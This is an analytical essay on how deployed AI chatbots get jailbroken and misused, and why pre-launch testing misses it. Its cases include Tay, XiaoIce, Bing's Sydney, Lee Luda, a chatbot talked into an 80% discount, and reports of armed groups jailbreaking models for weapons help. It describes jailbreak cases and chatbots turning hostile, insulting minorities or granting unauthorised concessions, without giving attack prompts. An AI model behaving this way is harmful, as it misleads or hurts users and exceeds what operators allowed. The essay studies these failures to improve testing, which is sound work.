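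Little-known companies also attract people who want money. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British firm's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot issued a code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the firm cancelled. The story comes from a social media post.

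Some users want material that harms other people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined communities on 4chan and Reddit that create sexual images of real people without their consent. 4chan users often discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and modified models that anyone can download, while Reddit users more often promoted commercial tools built for the purpose. Someone who can buy such a tool does not need a jailbreak, so stronger safeguards on general-purpose models would prevent only some of this abuse.

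The most serious reports concern armed groups and organised crime. AI Frontiers cites a report that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. According to the article, Russian cybercriminals have also already used jailbreaks.

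This evidence is second-hand and comes from two people working on AI safety who want a better system for reporting jailbreaks. They don't say how useful the models' answers were or where the attackers learned their methods. But a group that trains its members in jailbreaking presumably expects to gain something from it.

People who want the output have a strong reason to keep a working method secret, because developers block the methods they hear about. So the public record probably overstates the share of attackers who are playful or want attention.

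### What testing teams leave out

Developers have good reason to test hardest for severe harms, such as those that could kill people. But many members of the public would much rather get a chatbot to write a rude poem about a delivery company, and testers may never ask for one.

OpenAI could hardly have caught the Chevrolet failure in its own tests, since writing computer programs is one of ChatGPT's intended uses. Writing them became a failure only when a car dealer put the model on its website to answer questions about cars. The company that adapts the model has to test for this kind of failure, but a car dealer is unlikely to have a red team. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research quoted by CX Foundation, advises companies to build limits into the product as well as its instructions, and to test it with odd requests before launch and continuously afterwards.

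Such a test need not take many people or much time. Beauchamp needed ten minutes and White needed one question, so a few colleagues asked to spend an afternoon trying to produce the funniest screenshot they could would have had a good chance of finding both failures. The Autopian similarly suggested that companies get "some mischievous internet people" to check their work.

The public's persistence is harder to match. The most prolific account in Shen and colleagues' study refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted its methods to newer models. Enthusiasts can continue for as long as they stay interested, whereas paid testers normally stop when their contract ends.

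The product may also change after testing. DPD said that its chatbot had used AI successfully for years and blamed the swearing on an error after a system update the day before. If that is right, even a very thorough test before the original launch would have missed the problem Beauchamp exposed, and DPD needed to test the update as well.

### Are public jailbreakers unpaid testers?

Some people think Beauchamp and others like him help developers by finding faults for free. Inie and colleagues support this view, writing that the posts of a few very active users became a resource for model developers, who urgently needed red teamers. Members of professional teams told the researchers that they had also relied on Twitter to build their collections of attacks. After its bad weekend, Fullpath had a record of thousands of attempted abuses, and it added a feature that automatically bans pranksters.

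A screenshot of an attack can help a developer even if the person who shared it keeps the method secret. When a chatbot runs on the developer's own computers, as Fullpath's did, staff can often find the conversation in their logs and see what the user did.

But not everyone who jailbreaks a model is helping to test it. The Discord users who kept their prompts off public sites were trying to hide them from developers. Publishing a method informs the developer, but it also reaches people with worse intentions. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks was making them popular.

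The case for unpaid testers is fairly strong for embarrassing failures, because the public finds faults that nobody was paid to look for and the developer usually faces only a few days of ridicule. The case is much weaker for weapons and serious cybercrime, where a criminal may copy a published method before the developer can block it. AI Frontiers does not show that Boko Haram or the Russian criminals learned from hobbyists, but methods on public websites would be an obvious place to start. Discouraging hobbyists would not stop such groups, and developers would hear about fewer of the flaws that criminals might be using.

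Reporting a dangerous jailbreak privately avoids most of this problem if the developer responds. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak. He included evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

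## Why did a safe record with one group of users not carry over to another?

When Microsoft launched Tay in March 2016, it had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China for almost two years. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that its success had made his team wonder whether such a chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. Microsoft took Tay offline after sixteen hours. Bing Chat and the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda also went through trials with real users and ran into trouble within three weeks of launch, but there is some evidence that in both cases the problem had already appeared in the trial.

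### XiaoIce and Tay

XiaoIce plays a sympathetic, funny 18-year-old girl, and some of its users treat it as a friend. Lee's figure of 40 million may overstate how many people talked to it, because Fortune (2016) reported that it chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Even 15 million people is far more than any developer could recruit as testers, so a small sample can't explain why XiaoIce's record predicted Tay's so poorly.

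*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that early versions of the system picked suitable replies from a database of exchanges collected from social networks and forums, instead of composing sentences. Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations to the database after removing exchanges with inappropriate content or personal details. By 2018, these conversations supplied 70% of its replies. Microsoft also wrote some safe replies by hand for awkward moments.

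| | XiaoIce in China | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | WeChat, QQ, Weibo and others | Twitter and several other apps |
| Who saw the replies | One person or a chat group, and sometimes the public on Weibo | On Twitter, anyone |
| Learning from users | Reused old conversations after filtering | Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter with use, but how much it learned is unclear |
| Moderation | Microsoft's filters, plus the platforms' and the state's censorship | Filters on some subjects, but apparently none on many slurs |
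| Law | Tight limits on speech, especially about politics | Few limits on offensive speech |
| Audience | People looking for company or amusement | Young Americans, joined within hours by 4chan users |

People commonly attribute the two chatbots' different fates to national culture. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who found it tempting to blame "broader societal differences". His argument was mostly about censorship. Chinese censors delete forbidden messages, and users who send them can lose their accounts, so people are careful about what they write. This explanation is about the consequences users faced, so it would hold even if Chinese and American teenagers enjoyed provoking chatbots equally.

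Some Chinese users did abuse XiaoIce. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a user calls it stupid, shameless and a liar, and later claims to be falling in love with it. When Microsoft was choosing XiaoIce's personality, it labelled millions of people by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. It would have had little reason to do this if hardly anyone in China behaved badly online.

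A similar chatbot lasted much longer with American users. Microsoft later released a version of XiaoIce called Zo in the United States, on Facebook Messenger and other apps. One American talked to it for almost 24 hours, longer than Tay's whole first run. Zo made some offensive remarks, including one in 2017 that described the Qur'an as very violent, but it stayed up for more than two years. This is good evidence that an American audience alone did not cause Tay's failure. It doesn't show why Zo lasted, because Microsoft had by then learned from Tay and changed both the filters and the main platform.

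Several of the differences in the table can't be separated, because in China the platform, the censorship, the law and users' caution all came together. A user who never sent XiaoIce a racist message may have been polite, worried about losing an account, or uninterested in an insult that nobody else would see. The conversation logs would look the same in all three cases. Microsoft could more easily have studied the effect of public replies, by comparing how often people abused Tay on Twitter and on the other apps where it ran.

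Tay would post any phrase a user told it to repeat, a function XiaoIce may not have had. With the same command, a Chinese user could have made XiaoIce offensive in a minute, regardless of any cultural differences between the two groups of users. If XiaoIce lacked the command, its safe record was no evidence that the command was safe.

### XiaoIce's own troubles

The comparison with Tay also makes XiaoIce's record look better than it was. In November 2016 a Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that the company had "implemented filtering on a range of topics", but would not list them. XiaoIce therefore behaved well partly because Microsoft kept it from discussing certain topics. Microsoft could have done the same in any country, though it would have made the chatbot duller.

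The filters did not always work. In the summer of 2017, Tencent removed Microsoft's XiaoIce from its QQ messaging service, one of the largest in China, after screenshots circulated of the chatbot saying that its "China dream" was to go to America. An American company would hardly have counted that answer as a failure. A safety record therefore depends on who decides what is unsafe as well as on how users behave.

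Zhou and colleagues also worried that people might become addicted to XiaoIce or isolate themselves by talking only to it, harms that counting only offensive replies would miss. The longest typed conversation in their records lasted more than 29 hours, and Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health.

### Bing Chat in India and Indonesia

Microsoft tested Bing Chat in Asia before its launch in February 2023. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, people in India and Indonesia were using it in November 2022. The chatbot already called itself Sydney, spelled "Sidney" in some of the complaints.

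Those complaints were public. In late November 2022 a user in India posted a conversation with the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot had become rude, and when the user threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. Fortune (2023) described the exchange three months later, when millions of people had read about similar ones. Semafor reported that a support agent had answered the complaint but seemed puzzled by it. Support staff may not have known about the trial, which would have made it hard to pass the complaint to the people running it.

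Microsoft confirmed the trial only after outsiders had found the forum posts. In a statement quoted in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, the company described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing more than a year before. It added that what it learned had informed its work on the new Bing. The statement did not mention the rude replies or what anyone had done about them.

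Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of the strange conversations in February that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but users in India had already reported much the same behaviour. Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch, and could have done so from the start if it had connected those complaints with long sessions.

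A few complaints do not give a failure rate, and Microsoft has not said how many people took part in the trials. If the group was very large, a handful of angry posts might reasonably have looked like a minor fault. The model had also changed, so an engineer might have assumed the new one had solved the problem. Still, Bing Chat is a poor example of a safe record that failed to carry over, because the fault seen after launch had already appeared in the trials.

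### The dispute over the safety board

Some of the testing in India may also have broken an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a researcher at OpenAI, gave the *New York Times* a different account (Roose, 2024). He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He added that the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

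Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that the first release based on GPT-4 came in early 2023, after a review by a predecessor of the board. The NZ Herald carries an early version of the article that contains only this denial.

After publication, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight", a test on a limited share of users, in which some of the results came from a forerunner of GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Roose wrote that this confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. It did confirm the test and the missing review, but Shaw is not quoted on what the board did when it heard about the strange behaviour.

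OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a *New Yorker* account in which an employee took director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting in December 2022 and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

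It is unclear whether a proper review would have changed the launch. A review would at least have required someone to write down the trial's purpose and who would read the complaints. But if Kokotajlo is right that the board knew about the strange behaviour before the wider release, reviewing it earlier might simply have led to approval sooner.

### Lee Luda

National culture explains even less in the case of the chatbot Lee Luda, because the trial and the launch took place in the same country. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, gave the chatbot the character of a 20-year-old female student and released it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The company had built it from messages that people had sent on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. The Korea Times (2021) reported some 100 billion messages between couples, while the South China Morning Post reported 10 billion conversations.

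Scatter Lab had run a trial of its chatbot, Luda, in July 2020. The trial users liked Luda's casual, natural way of talking, and so did the public. More than 750,000 people used Luda within three weeks of the launch, and over 80% of them were teenagers, according to The Korea Times. Some members of an online forum soon began trading advice on drawing Luda into sexual conversations. Scatter Lab had expected harassment and had blocked certain words, but users got round the blocks by rephrasing.

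Luda also insulted minorities. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reported that it called lesbians disgusting and used a racial slur for Black people. Some of these remarks answered direct questions about what it thought of a group. Such questions are ordinary and involve no trick, though the people asking may have hoped for a shocking answer. The prejudice probably came from the private messages, which people had written without expecting a chatbot to repeat them to strangers.

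Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021, about 20 days after the launch. The company apologised, but in a statement quoted by VICE World News it also defended itself by describing Luda as "a childlike AI" that still had a lot to learn. Lee Youn-seok, who had taken part in the July trial, told VICE that the outcome was "predictable". This is weak evidence about what the trial revealed, because it is one tester's opinion given in hindsight. But anyone in the trial could have asked Luda about lesbians or disabled people, and a few dozen such questions might have been enough to reveal the problem.

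South Koreans disagreed about whom to blame. Lee Jae-woong, the former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, blamed Scatter Lab rather than the users who exploited its chatbot, Luda, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. His view seems right for the insults, which Luda produced with so little help from users. Blame for the harassment is harder to assign, because Scatter Lab foresaw it and tried to prevent it.

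Scatter Lab tested a new version of Luda in stages, then brought Luda back in October 2022 on Nutty, its own messaging app. The new Luda composed its replies instead of choosing them from old messages, and the company added a system that detected abusive users and could restrict them. Luda stayed in service, but Scatter Lab changed the model, the platform and the treatment of abusers all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

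Luda had much in common with XiaoIce, including a young female character, private conversations, and replies taken from what real people had written. Luda still failed within weeks, so private chat alone does not explain XiaoIce's success. XiaoIce's more careful filtering may have made the difference, although Chinese censorship could have had the same effect.

### Counting users by type

A trial and a launch can differ in how many people take part, who they are, and how often each type of person causes a failure. A simple formula combines the three. If N is the number of users,

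expected failures = N × (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …).

Here s₁ is the share of users in the first type, f₁ is the average number of failures each of them causes, and there is one term for each type.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 100,000 people, of whom 0.01%, or 10, are hostile. It then launches the chatbot to 1,000,000 people, and because the launch is in the news, 1% of them, or 10,000, are hostile. The launch has ten times as many users as the test but a thousand times as many hostile ones.

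Now suppose that one hostile user in 50 causes a failure, compared with one ordinary user in a million. The trial should produce about 0.2 failures from hostile users and 0.1 from ordinary ones, or 0.3 in total. It has roughly a 74% chance of producing none, in which case the company would call it a success. The launch should produce about 200 failures from hostile users and one from an ordinary user, whereas a company that knew the trial's true rate of 0.3 failures and multiplied it by ten would expect three.

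The forecast in this example fails only because the mix of users is different, since the chatbot and everyone's skill are unchanged. A larger trial with the same mix as the first would help little. If 0.01% of a million users were hostile, the company should expect three failures, and might conclude that the product was safe enough.

The formula also explains why trials are much better at finding some faults than others. If one ordinary user in 1,000 gets an offensive answer to an innocent question, a trial of 100,000 ordinary users should turn up about 100 such answers. Luda's insults and Bing Chat's rudeness were probably closer to this kind of fault. A trial of polite users can reveal such faults if somebody reads the results.

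The failure rates can rise, however, because attackers copy one another, as they did with Tay's repeat command. In the worked example, if a shared method raised hostile users' success rate from one in 50 to one in two, the launch would produce about 5,000 failures instead of 200. Ten hostile users scattered through a trial of 100,000 people will probably never meet, so the trial also underestimates how quickly a method would spread among hostile users after launch.

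### When a record can transfer

A developer can use one group's record to estimate the failure rate in another if it knows the failure rate for each type of user and roughly what share of the new group each type makes up. It can then put the new shares into the formula. This works only if the product stays the same, including its filters and any tools it can use, and the failure rate for each type stays roughly constant. Those rates may rise if replies become public, since a hostile user will try harder for an audience of millions. The developer also has to apply the new users' standard of what counts as a failure, as XiaoIce's "China dream" illustrates.

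The success rate of hostile users is the hardest number to estimate from a friendly trial. If all 10 hostile users in the example fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. At launch, that would mean 2,600 successes among 10,000 attackers. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 hostile users to try and all fail. If 0.01% of trial users are hostile, it would have to admit three million people to find that many. Recruiting 300 people to attack the system would be far cheaper, though they might attack it differently from the public.

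The developer can at least measure how many hostile users its trial had. Microsoft's labels for swearing and bullying show that sorting people by their conversations was practical years ago. Automatic labels make mistakes, and these matter a lot when hostile users are rare. A program that wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000 would flag about 100 of them in the example, along with at most 10 real attackers. But one person could read those 110 conversations in a day or two. If the trial turns out to have had almost no attackers, it should not count as evidence that attacks fail.

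Comparing groups within the trial is also useful. If hostile users in India and Indonesia succeed about equally often, a developer has some reason to expect a similar rate in a third country. If one group succeeds ten times as often as the other, the developer should find out why before relying on either figure. The future share of hostile users is harder to estimate because it depends on publicity, so a cautious developer would repeat the calculation with shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. With the failure rates in the example, a launch to a million people would produce about 20, 200 or 2,000 failures. After the launch, the developer can check the real share every day and revise the forecast.

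Complaints should be considered separately, because one detailed complaint can show that a fault exists even if it gives little indication of how common the fault is. Microsoft had a written record of at least one conversation in which its chatbot became hostile to a user. It could have given the opening of that conversation to the version it planned to launch, generated a few hundred continuations, and counted how often the chatbot became hostile again.

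## Are developers too optimistic about misuse?

Before the launches, a user had complained on Microsoft's own forum that Bing Chat was rude, and Meta had measured how often Galactica chose false answers. Both companies launched anyway. Perhaps their staff, like most people, expected their own plans to work and bad things to happen to somebody else. Psychologists have good evidence for both tendencies, and many programmers overlook security until somebody mentions it. There is much less evidence about AI developers, and some of it suggests that they took the risk deliberately.

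### Unrealistic optimism

For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. Any one student may have been right, but the group was too optimistic, because a class can't have better chances than its own average. The size of the error depended partly on how much control students thought they had over an event.

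Developers build their own safeguards, so they may well feel in control. *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) surveyed executives in charge of information systems and found that they were too optimistic about security threats. This bias was stronger when they compared themselves with distant organisations that shared little information with them, and it was related to how controllable they thought the threats were. *Perception deception*, a case study of a financial institution based on 24 interviews, also found that executives were too optimistic about security.

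The closest parallel to an AI developer judging misuse is a company judging the risk of attacks on a service it sells. Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann (2013), in *Cloud Computing Providers’ Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks*, found that cloud companies significantly underestimated the risks to their own services, which made them less inclined to pay for protection. A major cause of the underestimation was overconfidence about their control over the risks.

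Experience doesn't always correct the bias. Nautilus' *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average* describes a survey of people in Iowa City after a tornado struck in 2006. Even those in damaged neighbourhoods thought they were less likely than the average person to be affected by a future tornado, and they still thought so a year later.

But these studies mostly measure how people compare themselves with others. A developer can wrongly believe that its chatbot is safer than a rival's and still correctly expect a jailbreak on the first day. Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, also found that people are too optimistic about rare misfortunes but too pessimistic about common ones, because they think about their own chances and neglect everyone else's. Jailbreaks are common, so on this account developers should, if anything, overestimate their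 own model's risk relative to that of other models. Unrealistic optimism better explains why developers might misjudge rare events, such as a jailbreak that helps somebody carry out a serious attack.

### The inside view

People who plan a project tend to imagine the steps ahead and ignore how similar projects turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and argued that it makes forecasts too optimistic.

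Their best-known example is anecdotal. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on decision making. After a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons, and everyone thought they were doing well. Their estimates of the time left ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. His reply, quoted by Hayward (2013) in *Major projects*, was that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The expert had known all this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The work took eight years, according to *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, and the curriculum never came into use.

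Experiments support the story. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. People in these studies underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would.

A team judging misuse can make a similar mistake if it goes through the attacks it has prepared for and concludes that the safeguards work, without considering attacks that nobody has listed. The experiments on deadlines show that people neglect past results, but they can't show how large the error would be for misuse, because hostile users look for whatever the plan left out, whereas nobody was trying to make the theses late.

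### What programmers overlook

Some failures happen because nobody was looking for them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions did not mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

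Professionals behave in much the same way. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) interviewed developers about how they check one another's code. Only two mentioned security unprompted, and five more called it important after the interviewer raised it. One interviewee said he thought about it for "like 3 seconds" before deciding there was nothing to worry about.

Telling reviewers that code contains a flaw helps them much more when the flaw is linked to a well-known attack. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed code without knowing that the experiment was about security. The code contained one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check what users typed. One allowed a well-known attack on databases, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The other was not linked to a well-known attack, and only 14 of 66 found it. The researchers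 then told everyone who had missed a flaw that there was one. Of the 28 who had missed the database flaw, 13 then found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did.

General experience may not help either. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) cites an experiment by Oliveira and colleagues in which experienced developers were no better at noticing security problems caused by misunderstandings of ready-made software components. According to *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022), developers may expect such components to be secure by default. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model could easily make the same assumption.

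These experiments used ordinary code, and the participants had no product to defend. Research on how AI developers think about misuse consists mainly of interviews. Do and Jiang (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer science researchers, who generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but rarely did so. The main obstacles were an academic culture that rewards fast publication and the lack of a formal process.

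*Organization Matters*, the interview study of red teaming in China, suggests that even people whose job is to attack AI systems can have blind spots. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training and become less creative. Another worked from a government-supplied list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tested whether a chatbot would repeat them. Participants gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

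### What insiders expected

OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), Liam Fedus of OpenAI recalled that the model "couldn't even do arithmetic". A report quoted by Willison (2023) says employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that it had launched.

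This is a rare forecast by developers from around the time of a launch, but it was about popularity, which the staff underestimated. Ten times as many users meant roughly ten times as many attacks, so the effect on misuse was the same as if they had overestimated the product's safety.

About three months after ChatGPT's launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had not seen ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", because the underlying model was already in use and they considered it safe enough. Jan Leike, who led work on making models do what users want, said that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break it. Outside groups did the same and found unwanted answers, but only of kinds that the older model also gave. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the team's biggest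 worry was invented facts. Limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models, so the team released it.

Leike and Agarwal both said that jailbreaks had not surprised them. People may misremember what they expected, but OpenAI had warned in its announcement of ChatGPT's launch that the model would sometimes comply with harmful requests, so their account is credible. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics and care about the results. He thought better choices about training data might have reduced the problem. OpenAI seems to have accepted the risk of jailbreaks but misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT and what some of them would ask.

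Galactica is harder to classify, because Ross Taylor, who led the project, has explained its launch in two ways. In the November 2023 comment that Willison reproduced, he wrote that the team knew what the criticisms might be but "lost sight of the obvious" under its workload, and that they should have known better. Nine months later he told Lambert that the launch was "just a risk we decided to take", though probably a much larger one than they should have taken. He thought it would have succeeded in some reruns of history.

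The first account describes an oversight and the second a gamble, but both may be true, since a tired team can decide to take a risk and then fail to think about its size. Taylor was also looking back at a painful episode, and may have found it more comfortable to say "a risk we took" than "we forgot". In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau of Meta said only that today Meta would "manage the release", and did not describe the launch as a gamble.

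### Optimism, hindsight or a gamble?

Failures look more predictable once they have happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This is hindsight bias, and it affects anyone who judges a failed launch. Peter Lee called Tay's repeat function a "critical oversight", which is easier to see now than it was in early 2016, when that function was one feature among many and most of the others did no harm.

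This objection applies less to critics who wrote before the event, as Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky did. But their warnings were too general for a team to use in deciding which feature to remove.

The public also rarely hears about launches that go well. Suppose a company releases 100 products and gives each a 5% chance of an embarrassing failure. If five fail, its forecasts were accurate, but somebody who reads only about those five will think the company is always too optimistic. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft's red team had examined more than 100 products by January 2025. We can learn very little from Tay and Bing Chat about how most such launches turn out.

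Kahneman and Lovallo also argued that companies can be too cautious, because they consider each risk separately even though the gains and losses from many projects would partly cancel out. A developer with many products can reasonably accept a few embarrassing screenshots. The argument is much weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the harm from one such failure could outweigh the gains from many successful launches, and the victims don't share in the profits.

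Some managers know about a flaw and don't want to deal with it. A participant in *Organization Matters* described a test in which his team managed to pause the sensors of weather-prediction software. When the team used AI to invent weather disasters, managers at first thought the results might make good publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry so that regulators would leave it alone. Commercial pressure explains both companies' behaviour better than optimism or a lack of imagination does.

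Several kinds of evidence could help separate optimism from a gamble:

| Evidence | Suggests optimism | Suggests a deliberate gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts written before several launches | Too low again and again | About right on average |
| Staff's ratings of their own and a rival's equally safe product | Their own rated safer | Both rated about the same |
| Preparations for launch day | Nobody assigned to watch for attacks | Monitoring, limits on use and a plan for withdrawal |
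| Staff's private messages after an attack | Surprise at the kind or number of attacks | Little surprise, though perhaps regret |

The first kind is the most useful, but the forecasts have to include numbers. "We expect 50 successful attacks in the first week" can be proved wrong, unlike Anthropic's undated warning about universal jailbreaks in Fable 5. OpenAI has compared numerical forecasts with later results, but mostly for unwanted behaviour in typical conversations. No known study has collected developers' own forecasts of hostile use before a series of launches and scored them afterwards. Without such a study, nobody can say how optimistic developers are about misuse, or whether they are more optimistic than anyone else.

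### Do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to ask people to look for security flaws. Braz and colleagues had 150 people review code containing two of them. Those asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the results, even one written for those particular flaws. Checklists may be more useful while developers are writing the code. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new flaw if the developers had not followed a checklist. But that study wasn't an experiment, and careful developers may simply be more likely to use checklists. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* also mentions an experiment in which making people plan first had a small effect on security.

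In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team supposes that its project has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. For a chatbot, the leader might announce that a screenshot from launch day is on the front page of a newspaper and ask everyone what it shows. The exercise makes it easier for a junior employee to raise a problem, because finding problems is the task.

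The evidence for premortems is encouraging but indirect. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they imagined that it had definitely happened. Klein has described this as a 30% improvement in identifying the correct reasons, but a count of reasons doesn't show whether they are correct. In 2010 Klein and two colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing arguments for and against it. Lower confidence helps only if people were too confident to begin with. No known published trial has tested premortems on AI misuse, and a premortem can only uncover failures that a participant can imagine.

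Forecasting from past launches avoids some of this problem, because nobody has to imagine the attack. Buehler and colleagues found that students' forecasts were no longer too optimistic when they had to connect their past experience with the task at hand. The timing of the first exploit is reasonably clear for seven AI launches from Tay to Claude Opus 4.6, and in six of them somebody found one within about a day. The obvious forecast for Fable 5 was therefore a public claim of an exploit within about a day, which is what happened. The sample is biased towards models that people broke quickly, but that matters little to a team deciding how many staff should be on duty in the first week.

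It is hard to choose which past launches to compare a new one with. OpenAI judged ChatGPT by its underlying model, which had been available for months without causing much alarm, but the earlier users were mostly software developers, while ChatGPT was open to anyone. Microsoft similarly compared Tay with XiaoIce. Meta had better precedents for Galactica. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* points out that Meta's researchers had admitted that an earlier language model, OPT-175B, had a "high propensity" for racism and bias, and BlenderBot's offensive remarks were only three months old. A cautious team would compare its product with several groups of past launches and prepare for the worst of them. Even then, no earlier launch would have led Anthropic to expect a government order three days after releasing Fable 5.

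Buehler's finding that people were not too optimistic about other people's deadlines gives some support for review by people who don't own the product. But reviewers also need to think like the public. One participant in *Organization Matters* worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists helped design. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot asked the questions. Another participant's company recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional red teamers. *Reality Check* (2025), which proposes new ways to evaluate AI, similarly recommends public testers because they may find uses that experts would not consider. Neither work measures how many more failures such testers find.

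A developer could measure its optimism about misuse with little effort. Before each launch, it could ask the product team, the red team and some outsiders to write down how many successful attacks they expect in the first week, what kinds, and how soon the first will come. After five or six launches, it would know which group's forecasts were most accurate.

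## How do launch dates and competition affect testing?

A developer that expects misuse may still lack the time to test for it, or the will to act on what its testers find. Companies often set a launch date before testing has finished, sometimes with a rival's launch in mind. Employees of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have told journalists that safety work suffered as a result. Most spoke anonymously, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI dispute much of what they said.

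### Less time to test

Developers test the finished model last, so if development runs late and the launch date doesn't move, testing gets shorter. GPT-4o is the best-documented example. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that staff had squeezed new tests into a single week. The tests checked whether the model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun, and one person said that "we basically failed at the process."

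A member of the team that ran the tests replied that a week had been tight but sufficient. The team had rehearsed and booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which had already been tested, if the tests revealed anything alarming. This plan was sensible because it let the company keep its date without releasing a model that had failed, but it worked only if a week was long enough to find the problem. OpenAI's safety advisers also had little time to study the results. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

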